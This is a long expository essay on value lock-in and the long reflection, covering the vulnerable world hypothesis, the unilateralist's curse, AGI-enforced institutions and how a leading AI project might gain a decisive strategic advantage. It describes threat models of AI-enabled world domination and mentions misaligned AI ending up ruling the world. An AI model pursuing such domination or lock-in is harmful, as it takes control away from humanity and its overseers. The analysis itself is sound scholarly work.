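# How falling technology costs change the number of actors able to lock in values

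## What it takes to end collective deliberation by locking in values

The long reflection is a proposal in moral philosophy that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes it could never recover from, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only then make irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems. Its main advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. One way to end the second stage, the deliberation period, is value lock-in, an event after which powerful actors will very probably hold only values from a much smaller set than was possible before. Such an event might become possible with transformative AI, which can do most of the work people do, including research, and so changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI is also becoming cheaper to build, copy and run, which raises the question of how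 many states, firms, groups or people would have the means to end the deliberation period, and whether transformative AI would raise or lower that number.

### The case for waiting, and its weak point

*What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the three phases that humanity passes through in Ord's book *The Precipice*: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is a condition in which the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is low and stays low. It matters that the risk stays low because even a very small yearly risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough time.

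The argument for waiting starts from humanity's moral record. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, observes that persecution and intolerance have declined over the centuries, but that parts of the world have barely begun to make this progress and that people still inflict injustices on billions of farmed animals. MacAskill made a similar case in two 2018 interviews, quoted at length in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Aristotle was morally committed and well ahead of his time, yet he thought slavery was justified as a precondition for some people's good lives. MacAskill thinks it likely that people today hold beliefs just as bad. He proposes that perhaps ten billion people, with far more intelligence and knowledge than anyone has now, spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable and hold off on settling the stars in the meantime. He compares this period, set against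 the billions of years that may lie ahead, to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. In the later interview, he extended it to perhaps a million years.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, raise the idea of a long reflection lasting tens of thousands of years as a research question, without endorsing it. They cite alongside it a standard result in economics that someone who faces an irreversible decision, and expects to learn something relevant soon, does better to wait. They also note that the people who eventually decide may not share the values of those who waited. The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. These proposals vary so widely that they are rough indications of scale more than estimates.

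Collective deliberation lasts only as long as every actor able to make an irreversible choice for everyone else refrains from making one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will not leave, it should expect to end up in one eventually. Suppose, for illustration, that this yearly chance is *p*. The chance of still deliberating after *T* years is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is one in 10,000, deliberation has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Now suppose that *N* actors have the means to end the period, and that each has the same small, independent chance *q* of doing so in a given year. Then *p* is roughly *Nq*, and for a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 years, *Nq* has to stay near one in 100,000. With ten actors, each could carry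 a yearly risk of about one in a million. With a million actors, each would have to stay near one in 100 billion. Real actors watch and imitate one another, so their risks would not be independent, but the calculation shows why the number of actors matters as well as how each behaves.

A defender of the long reflection can reply that existential security is supposed to keep lowering *p* each year. That may be so, but Finnveden and colleagues observe that a world in which stable states have become permanently unlikely has already stabilised something. The deliberation period would itself depend on a modest lock-in of the rule that nobody may lock in anything else. According to the EA Forum entry, Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, and the economist Robin Hanson (2021) raise a related objection. To remove nearly all existential risk, humanity would have to make large, irreversible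 decisions about global governance, space and cognitive enhancement, which the long reflection was meant to postpone. This objection seriously weakens the idea of two cleanly separated stages, but it is less of a problem for the more modest aim of keeping most choices open for as long as possible.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes having more than a trivial probability. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, these actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value outside it. "Very unlikely" here means unlikely to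 an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and can predict everything except processes as chaotic as the weather. Lock-in need not last forever, and a few million years is enough if it substantially changes how good the future is.

Ord's older definition of lock-in required key aspects of a civilisation's future to become almost impossible to change, but one then has to specify for whom it is impossible. A ruler who could repeal his constitution tomorrow, but never will, has locked it in by any sensible reading. MacAskill makes this point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He prefers the newer definition, though he notes that its terms "notable" and "significantly" draw no bright line. Any count of actors who could cause lock-in is therefore vague too. The newer definition also counts good outcomes as lock-in. A society that deliberates for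 10,000 years before settling on its values has locked them in about as firmly as a conqueror who never deliberated, and Finnveden and colleagues list this as a drawback of their wording.

### Three requirements, and the power they presuppose

Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, a lasting institution could pursue almost any set of values if it could preserve information, execute its founders' intentions and prevent disruption. They claim this is feasible but mostly leave open how likely it is.

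Preserving information is the easiest part. The Bible records some of what the people who wrote it believed, but too little to determine what they would have thought of a dilemma raised by a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds and ask them. Storing many copies of the same data protects it from random damage, because the chance that errors corrupt a majority of the copies falls exponentially with their number. Keeping the copies in many places protects the data from earthquakes and fires. Error correction can also keep long computations accurate with modest overhead, since a calculation of *w* steps then needs on the order of *w* log *w* steps.

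Executing intentions is harder. Someone has to build AI systems that pursue the intended goals, which is the unsolved alignment problem, and then keep those goals from drifting as the systems learn. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. Human-level systems would suffice, and they could be slow and wasteful, because a dominant institution could forbid faster rivals. To prevent drift, the institution could reset its systems often, start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important judgment, and have many copies with different histories vote. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or technological progress altogether. The researchers think it more likely than not that such measures would practically eliminate internal drift, though they concede that they cannot identify and exclude every source of it. If alignment fails outright, they expect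 misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, which would not preserve collective deliberation either.

The remaining requirement is preventing disruption, and here they consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or colonising space on their own. They argue that the institution could afford this. In 2022, eight high-end AI chips, whose combined computing speed probably equalled or exceeded that of a human brain, rented for about $10 an hour. In a rich economy with far more AI systems than people, assigning one AI system to watch each person would therefore take a small fraction of total capacity. They make an exception for alien civilisations, and they are least sure about cybersecurity, where a single hack might do worldwide harm because power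 is so centralised.

All of this explains how an actor could keep dominance, but not how it would gain it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that step. Their summary claim begins with a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and arm it. Even the easy version of alignment depends on the same assumption, since only a dominant institution can ban its competitors.

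MacAskill turns the argument into a procedure in the Forethought essay, and he too starts from the top. He assumes a global hegemon, which might be a country, a company, an allied coalition or a world government, and which wants to fix some constitution indefinitely. The hegemon would then:

1. align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
2. give the AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by designing all military and police AIs and robots to obey the constitution and to defer to the AGI in disputes;
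3. store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in several locations;
4. reload the original AGI to check that the systems now doing the work have kept their goals as they learned.

Anyone with a good enough model and the hardware to run it can align it, copy it and reload it. Reloading an earlier copy to consult it would be like the US Supreme Court questioning Madison and Hamilton. But enforcement requires handing the armies and the police over to a machine, which only someone who already commands them can do.

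MacAskill relaxes the assumption in places. A single country could do the same within its own borders, and the result would last indefinitely if that country later became the hegemon or could keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty that AGI enforces, if each could verify how the other had built its military and police systems. In what he calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that can secure itself for ten years may use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty. If he is right, an actor needs only enough power at the start to stay in place while it builds the rest of the apparatus, though his example still begins with a one-world government.

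### Ways to end deliberation other than conquest

These arguments are mostly about an actor dominating everyone else. An actor could also irreversibly decide part of the future without defeating its rivals. The Forethought essay's main example is space settlement. Sending small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours, which is vastly more than humanity produces now. Each craft could carry an AGI and the robots to build up an industry on arrival. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets there first can keep it. Such a settler would need launch capacity, energy and a head start.

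The settler locks in values only for what it holds. The rest of humanity could go on deliberating about the remainder, at least until others began settling too. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in broadly enough to include a case where many independent groups send out colonisation waves and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though no single set of values has won. MacAskill adds that people who can edit their own minds might make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable, which would be a partial step towards lock-in. This would matter for the long run mainly if the same people held power for an extremely long time.

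Destroying civilisation also ends deliberation. Extinction is a lock-in event in the broad sense, but it is not value lock-in, because nobody is left to hold the winning values. Destroying civilisation also doesn't require an aligned AGI, a durable institution or an army of watchers. A sufficiently bad pathogen might be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable-world hypothesis is that some technology might make such devastation easy for many people. An estimate of how many people could wreck civilisation is therefore poor evidence of how many could lock in their values, without a further argument about the means each requires.

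### Means, will and thresholds

A capable actor is a state, firm, group or person with the means to end the deliberation period, whether or not it wants to. A capable actor that tries to end it is a defector. A defector can still fail if others notice and stop the attempt in time. Means, will and the chance of being stopped are easy to confuse. Writers who disagree about how many defectors to expect may still agree entirely about who has the means.

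The evidence is mixed on whether actors would want to lock in their values. MacAskill lists rulers who purged their rivals, from Innocent III to Pol Pot, and he thinks self-interest will be a stronger motive once people can live indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would want great stability just to survive their own lifetimes. But they also grant that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal its founders could never revise. It is also easy to imagine decent people ending deliberation. In an interview quoted by MichaelA, MacAskill imagines people who have obedient AIs running the economy and simply tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He calls this reckless because it closes off options.

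The number of actors able to lock in values depends heavily on whether lock-in requires meeting a fixed or a relative threshold. A fixed threshold is a level of capability that suffices for lock-in whatever others have. Interstellar settlement is a fair example, provided that star systems are easy to hold and nobody intercepts the launch. A craft that can reach another star and build an industry there works just as well if a hundred other groups own one, although they may reach the nearest stars first. A relative threshold is a level that suffices only if it exceeds what others have by some margin, as is the case for domination. A robot army that could subdue the world of 2026 would be of little use against neighbours with equally good armies. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe likewise controls far more loyal AI systems than there are humans or disloyal AI systems. It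 may also have to stay at the cutting edge, because those watching a much more capable AI may not understand what it is doing.

If the price of a capability falls for everyone, more actors cross a fixed threshold. Where the threshold is relative, an equal gain for all leaves the ranking as it was. (Relative thresholds also blur the line between lacking the means and being stopped. The strength that others have belongs to the means; what they do about a particular attempt, such as detecting or sabotaging it, belongs to the chance of being stopped.)

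States, firms, small groups and individuals could all in principle lock in values. States have armies, territory and the power to tax. Firms build the most capable AI models, and MacAskill's hegemon could be a company. Small groups and individuals start with neither advantage, and much of the dispute is over whether cheap AI could make up for that. A dictator acts with his state's means, so counting both him and his state counts the same power twice. A faction that could use AI to seize a state is a separate case because it starts without the state's means.

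There are roughly four views on how falling technology costs change the number of actors able to lock in values. The first is that cheaper technology increases the number, because actors with smaller budgets can afford the necessary means. The second is that advanced AI reduces the number, perhaps to one, because whoever develops it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. The third is that the ability to lock in values depends on relative power, so a capability everyone has lets nobody dominate. The fourth is that control of scarce inputs, such as advanced chips, determines the number, however cheap everything else becomes.

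## The view that cheaper technology adds capable actors

Most people could not lock in their values today because they lack the money for the necessary equipment and skilled help, both of which technology could make cheaper. The most developed versions of this argument are mainly about weapons of mass destruction and the cost of training AI models. Applying them to lock-in is the weakest part of the case.

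### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. A bomb also takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found a way to build a nuclear weapon out of nothing more than glass, metal and a battery.

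Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he had convinced the US government, it might have banned nuclear physics research and closed the university departments. Some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have guessed the secret, and scientists in other countries would have discovered it independently. The remaining option would be to restrict the materials. A modern society can't do without metal, but in Bostrom's optimistic scenario it might ban glass and confiscate batteries, probably only after losing a few cities, and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and summary executions. In his pessimistic scenario, societies split into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is able to build a bomb.

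The thought experiment illustrates his vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
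2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Actors have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

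The more damage a weapon does with each use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilisation would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, well-funded terrorists would be much more dangerous than they are now, but most cities would probably survive. Now suppose that those five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because one success would be enough, and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought biological and nuclear weapons.

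Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that persuading half of them to change their minds would cut the risk of disaster by perhaps 5% or 10%. The number of users needed to devastate civilisation depends on the weapon. If each user can kill a million people, it takes many users, and if each can kill a billion, it takes one. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required is between half the residual and the whole of it. A simple calculation gives a figure similar to Bostrom's. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four orders of magnitude, a factor of two covers about 7.5% of that range.

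In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He notes that many people in tech think they are, through guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking, but he has yet to see anyone produce a data series with such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality that rises ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. However, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons score about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also worries that extreme and unlikely cases are a poor guide to policy.

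This is reasonable evidence against a steady trend, but much weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and nothing in the planet's history would suggest that it was possible. But once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the sands alight, and the fire would keep spreading by drawing more oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nobody has shown which of the two describes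 Earth. Sandberg's remark about support teams is less reassuring if transformative AI arrives, since it could do much of their work.

### How a capability gets cheaper

The fall in cost is much easier to document for AI than for weapons. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what it does to the spread of a capability. An actor invests some amount of money in the computation for training a model. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model performs after training with that many operations. If *h* is the function that converts dollars into operations, and *a* is the function that converts operations into performance, then

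performance = *a*(*h*(investment)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear suddenly once performance passes a certain level.

Both functions improve over time, as chips get cheaper and researchers find better training methods. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As a result, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance, so every actor's best model improves, including the leader's (the performance effect).

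Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with an unspecified "Capability X" and three actors: a large investor who works at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can afford the performance that X requires. The large investor can afford it after one round of improvements, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the investor and the company have substantially better models.

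If X met a fixed threshold for lock-in, the number of capable actors at any time would be the number who could afford X at its current price. This number could rise quickly as the price fell, because small budgets are far more common than large ones. For example, if halving the price always doubled the number of actors who could afford X, a 200-fold fall in price, like that of the image classifier, would multiply the number of capable actors by 200.

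The basic model assumes that everyone's investment stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from improvements, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others, and they keep many of their algorithmic advances secret. OpenAI published details of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy delays other actors in reaching a given capability, while higher spending only widens the leaders' advantage. Small actors can also use models they haven't trained, by paying for access to a leader's model, downloading one whose developer has released its parameters, or stealing one. This gives them a capability long before they could afford to train a model that has it.

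Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first in the models of large investors and later reach many others. Some specialised models are exceptions because they are cheap to train from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training computation of the language model GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Large investors could use their better models for defence, for instance by finding and fixing security holes in software before others can exploit them with weaker models. Defence may be harder in biology, since even a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat worse one. The case for the access effect is therefore strongest where the threshold is fixed, as it is for a doomsday pathogen, and it is much less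 clear that the threshold for locking in values is fixed.

### The odds with many actors

Most people who could do something terrible would never do it, but small chances add up over many actors just as they do over many years. If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of acting, then all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

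Suppose each capable actor has a 0.01% chance each year of trying to end the deliberation period, or about 1% over a century. With ten actors, the chance that at least one tries during that century is about 9.5%. With a hundred it is about 63%, and with a thousand it is over 99.9%. If the actors all obeyed the same authority and always made the same choice, the chance would stay at about 1% however many there were.

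Defectors may also have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider actors who all want what is best for everyone but judge independently whether some action would be good. In one of their examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. The most optimistic actor in effect decides for everyone, and is likely to overestimate the benefits by a larger margin as the number of actors grows. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

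In their model, no actor is selfish or biased towards acting, and each actor's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If an action is bad by one standard deviation of these errors, a single actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors and over 80% with ten.

The same thing happens when any one actor can spoil a project that needs everyone's cooperation, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues do not discuss the long reflection, but it seems to be such a project, since it requires every capable actor to keep waiting. Someone who sincerely believes he already knows what is valuable, and that every further century of waiting wastes an enormous amount of it, would have a good motive for ending the wait.

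They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They might hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, an actor who knows of one other actor should go ahead only if the benefit seems greater than about half a standard deviation of the error, and one who knows of three others should require a full standard deviation. Scientists have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. But that was one profession waiting for less than a year, whereas a deliberation period would need the same restraint for centuries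 from every capable actor, including those who don't care about the common good.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies similar arithmetic to how long civilisations survive. He built the model to estimate how long an alien civilisation would send signals that humans might detect, but it applies equally well to Earth. *E* is the number of individuals, coalitions or states that control some means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the chance per year that each of them will use it. The probability that civilisation lasts *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). For small *P*, the median lifetime is about 0.7/(*EP*) years, and the mean is at most about 1/(*EP*). If *E* rises tenfold, civilisation's expected lifetime falls to a tenth, unless each actor becomes ten times less likely to act.

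Sotos puts *E* at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two actors, a median lifetime of 1,000 years requires each to have a yearly chance of ending civilisation below about 0.035%. To see how far biotechnology might raise *E*, he counted the people who had written papers on genetic techniques listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. He found more than 1.5 million over eight years, about 180,000 of whom had written at least five papers. If some future technique gave a million people the means to end civilisation, and each had a one in a billion chance per year of using it, the median lifetime would be about 700 years. If *E* were 10,000 and *P* one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years.

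These numbers illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts. The technique is hypothetical, and the authors are people who might learn to use it. *E* is also supposed to count only actors whom defences would fail to stop, so a good vaccine could reduce it sharply. The figure of two is open to question too. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, its leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Sotos would count settlements on different planets as separate civilisations, because a single attack need not reach them all. Spreading into space would therefore protect humanity from its most destructive members, but it is one of the irreversible choices that the long reflection was supposed to postpone.

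Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, partly agrees with the objection that almost nobody able to cause such harm would want to. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he bets that biological attacks will not follow as soon as they become widely possible. But "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions. He thinks that unskilled and disturbed people might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. If so, the people able to attack may become more willing, on average, as the technology spreads. The first people able to use a new biological technique would be trained scientists in a few laboratories, whom employers can screen, and later ones would be closer to a random sample of the population.

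The objection is stronger against the precision of the numbers. The figure of over 99.9% for a thousand actors assumes that *p* is known. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that no capable actor would ever defect, and an even chance that each has a 0.02% risk of defecting each year. The average yearly risk per actor is still 0.01%, but the chance of a defection within a century is now only about 50%. With very many actors, that chance depends almost entirely on whether the will to act is rare or practically absent, and nobody has good data on that for acts no one has yet been able to commit.

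The number of people who want to cause mass destruction can also change. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism drives people into the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it. A government that adopts harsh surveillance to stop mass killers could therefore drive some people to become mass killers.

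### From destruction to lasting control

A lone nihilist with a sufficiently deadly pathogen could end the deliberation period without locking in any values. The argument from falling costs applies to value lock-in only if lock-in becomes easy in the same way that destruction does, and in several respects it does not.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis sets a fairly low threshold for devastation: any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. People might recover from either and start deliberating again, although in the easy-nukes case they would still know how to make the bombs, or would relearn it when they relearned the physics. Bostrom also defines a stronger version, in which the catastrophe is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Only this version bears directly on whether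 collective deliberation would end permanently, and there is less evidence for it.

Another difference is that separate acts of destruction add up, while attempts to lock in values mostly get in each other's way. In the easy-nukes case, each person with a bomb destroys one city, and civilisation falls because hundreds of people do this without needing to coordinate. But if a hundred people each try to impose a different creed on the world, the likely result is a long fight. Space settlement is an exception, since groups that settle different stars need not conflict. The argument from falling costs applies fairly well there, provided that launching such expeditions does become cheap enough for many groups to afford.

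Lock-in also has to last, whereas destruction can be over quickly. A pathogen can keep spreading after the person who released it dies, but an actor who wants to lock in values has to go on preventing disruption. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favoured new values among the things that upset earlier regimes. AI might remove the problem of a ruler's death, but cheap weapons would make foreign intervention a greater threat. If thousands of people could each make a doomsday pathogen, a would-be ruler would have to find and disarm practically all of them, then prevent anyone else from acquiring the means. The spread of destructive power could therefore reduce the number of actors able to lock in their values. None of the work on mass destruction addresses this directly, but it follows from combining that work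 with the requirement to prevent disruption.

However, only a person with very unusual values wants to destroy civilisation and probably die in the process. Far more people would like their religion, their nation or their idea of justice to prevail permanently, and some would act defensively, for fear that someone worse would do it first. Bostrom describes the same pressure between nuclear powers. If whoever strikes first survives and the other side does not, even a government that wants peace has a reason to strike. He points out that such a situation is dangerous even with only a handful of actors, because the incentive affects normal people. So if the means of lock-in did become cheap, each capable actor would probably be much more likely to use them than to use a pathogen, and the likelihood might rise further as each actor saw more rivals.

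If thousands of people could cause mass destruction, fear of them could also lead the world to build the institution best able to lock in its values, a world government. Bostrom argues that stabilising a world with easy mass destruction would take extremely effective policing, and in some cases strong global governance as well. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously, and calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He admits that such a system could help despots survive rebellions. He also admits that if an ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because no experiments elsewhere could reveal a better way.

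## The view that advanced AI reduces the number of capable actors

A single actor could come to decide the long-run future by capturing a world government. A state or firm could also do so by getting so far ahead in AI that nobody else can resist it. On this view, falling costs add capable actors only until somebody gains such a lead, after which the number drops, perhaps to one.

### Decisive advantage and the singleton

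An actor with a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), could establish a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

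A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise goes almost unnoticed, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It does not have to lock in any values. It could protect the deliberation period by preventing arms races and a rush to settle space, but it alone would also be able to end that period at any time.

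Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend is fairly weak evidence, since the number of independent states rose sharply in the twentieth century as empires broke up. He also argues that whoever gains a decisive lead through an AI breakthrough could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

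Whether a lead is decisive depends on how fast AI improves. In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leading technology projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals, according to Katja Grace's summary of a chapter of his book for an online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). If AI takes decades to go from human level to far beyond it, several projects will probably make the transition together, but if it takes weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else starts. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on the EA Forum, similarly argues that among AI systems that seek power for themselves, one is likely to dominate if the first rises quickly compared with the delay before the next.

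The argument needs three premises: AI speeds up AI research, the gains stay with the leader, and the leader uses its advantage before others catch up.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of the world's thinking, but once its share rivals that of humans, total research effort will start to grow at roughly AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think progress will be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower in those that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments.

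Faster progress does not by itself favour the leader. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same, even if the rate is enormous. Tom Davidson considers a different possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). After AGI, growth might be super-exponential for a while, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A simple way to represent this is to let the size *A* of an economy change according to

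d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + *b*).

Growth is exponential if *b* is zero, while larger economies grow at a faster rate if *b* is positive. Suppose *b* is 1 and the leader starts 10% larger than its rival. When the rival has doubled, the leader is 22% larger than the rival, and when the rival has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times the rival's size.

According to a summary in Forethought's newsletter, the leader could eventually produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, but only if it tried hard to outgrow everyone else. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. MacAskill relies on the same mechanism in the earlier Forethought essay on lasting influence. Even if the world avoids a takeover by a very small group, he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others, because a small lead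 could soon become decisive under super-exponential growth.

In the simple model, however, the rival follows the same growth curve as the leader with a fixed delay. If the rival starts six months behind, it is still six months behind when the leader is eleven times its size. Growth can't accelerate forever, and the rival will reach any physical limit six months after the leader does. The leader's advantage is therefore huge but temporary, unless the leader uses it to hold the rival back.

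### Whether the gains stay with the leader

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the main objection in a guest contribution to Grace's post. New technologies usually spread. Their inventors sell them because a technology is worth more when more people use it. A small group with better technology will also do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage makes up for its small size. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. On that estimate, a project with $100 billion would need to become roughly 100 times more productive. Grace adds that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of taking over the world, although writing might have looked like a good way to speed up all further progress.

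One reply is that a project can lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a model in which each project can use all published innovations plus its own unpublished ones. Suppose nine projects each make ten innovations a year and publish them all, while the leader makes twelve and publishes none. Each year the leader can use 102 new innovations and each rival can use 90, although the rivals together make more than seven times as many as the leader. The gap widens every year, and faster if innovations speed up research.

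This depends heavily on the leader being more secretive than its rivals. If all ten projects published half their work, the leader could use 57 innovations a year and each rival 56. The rivals could also form a coalition and share their work only with one another, which would give each member 90 innovations a year and the leader only its own 12. Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be hard to organise, because progress in AI depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He also argues that a successful coalition would in effect be one more project, which might then gain a decisive advantage itself. If so, the number of capable actors would still fall, but a coalition whose members all had to agree would be less likely to lock in values than a single state.

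Kokotajlo uses military history since the Industrial Revolution to estimate how large a lead would give a decisive advantage. He argues that on several occasions the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years might give as much advantage as a thirty-year lead did then. He estimates at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

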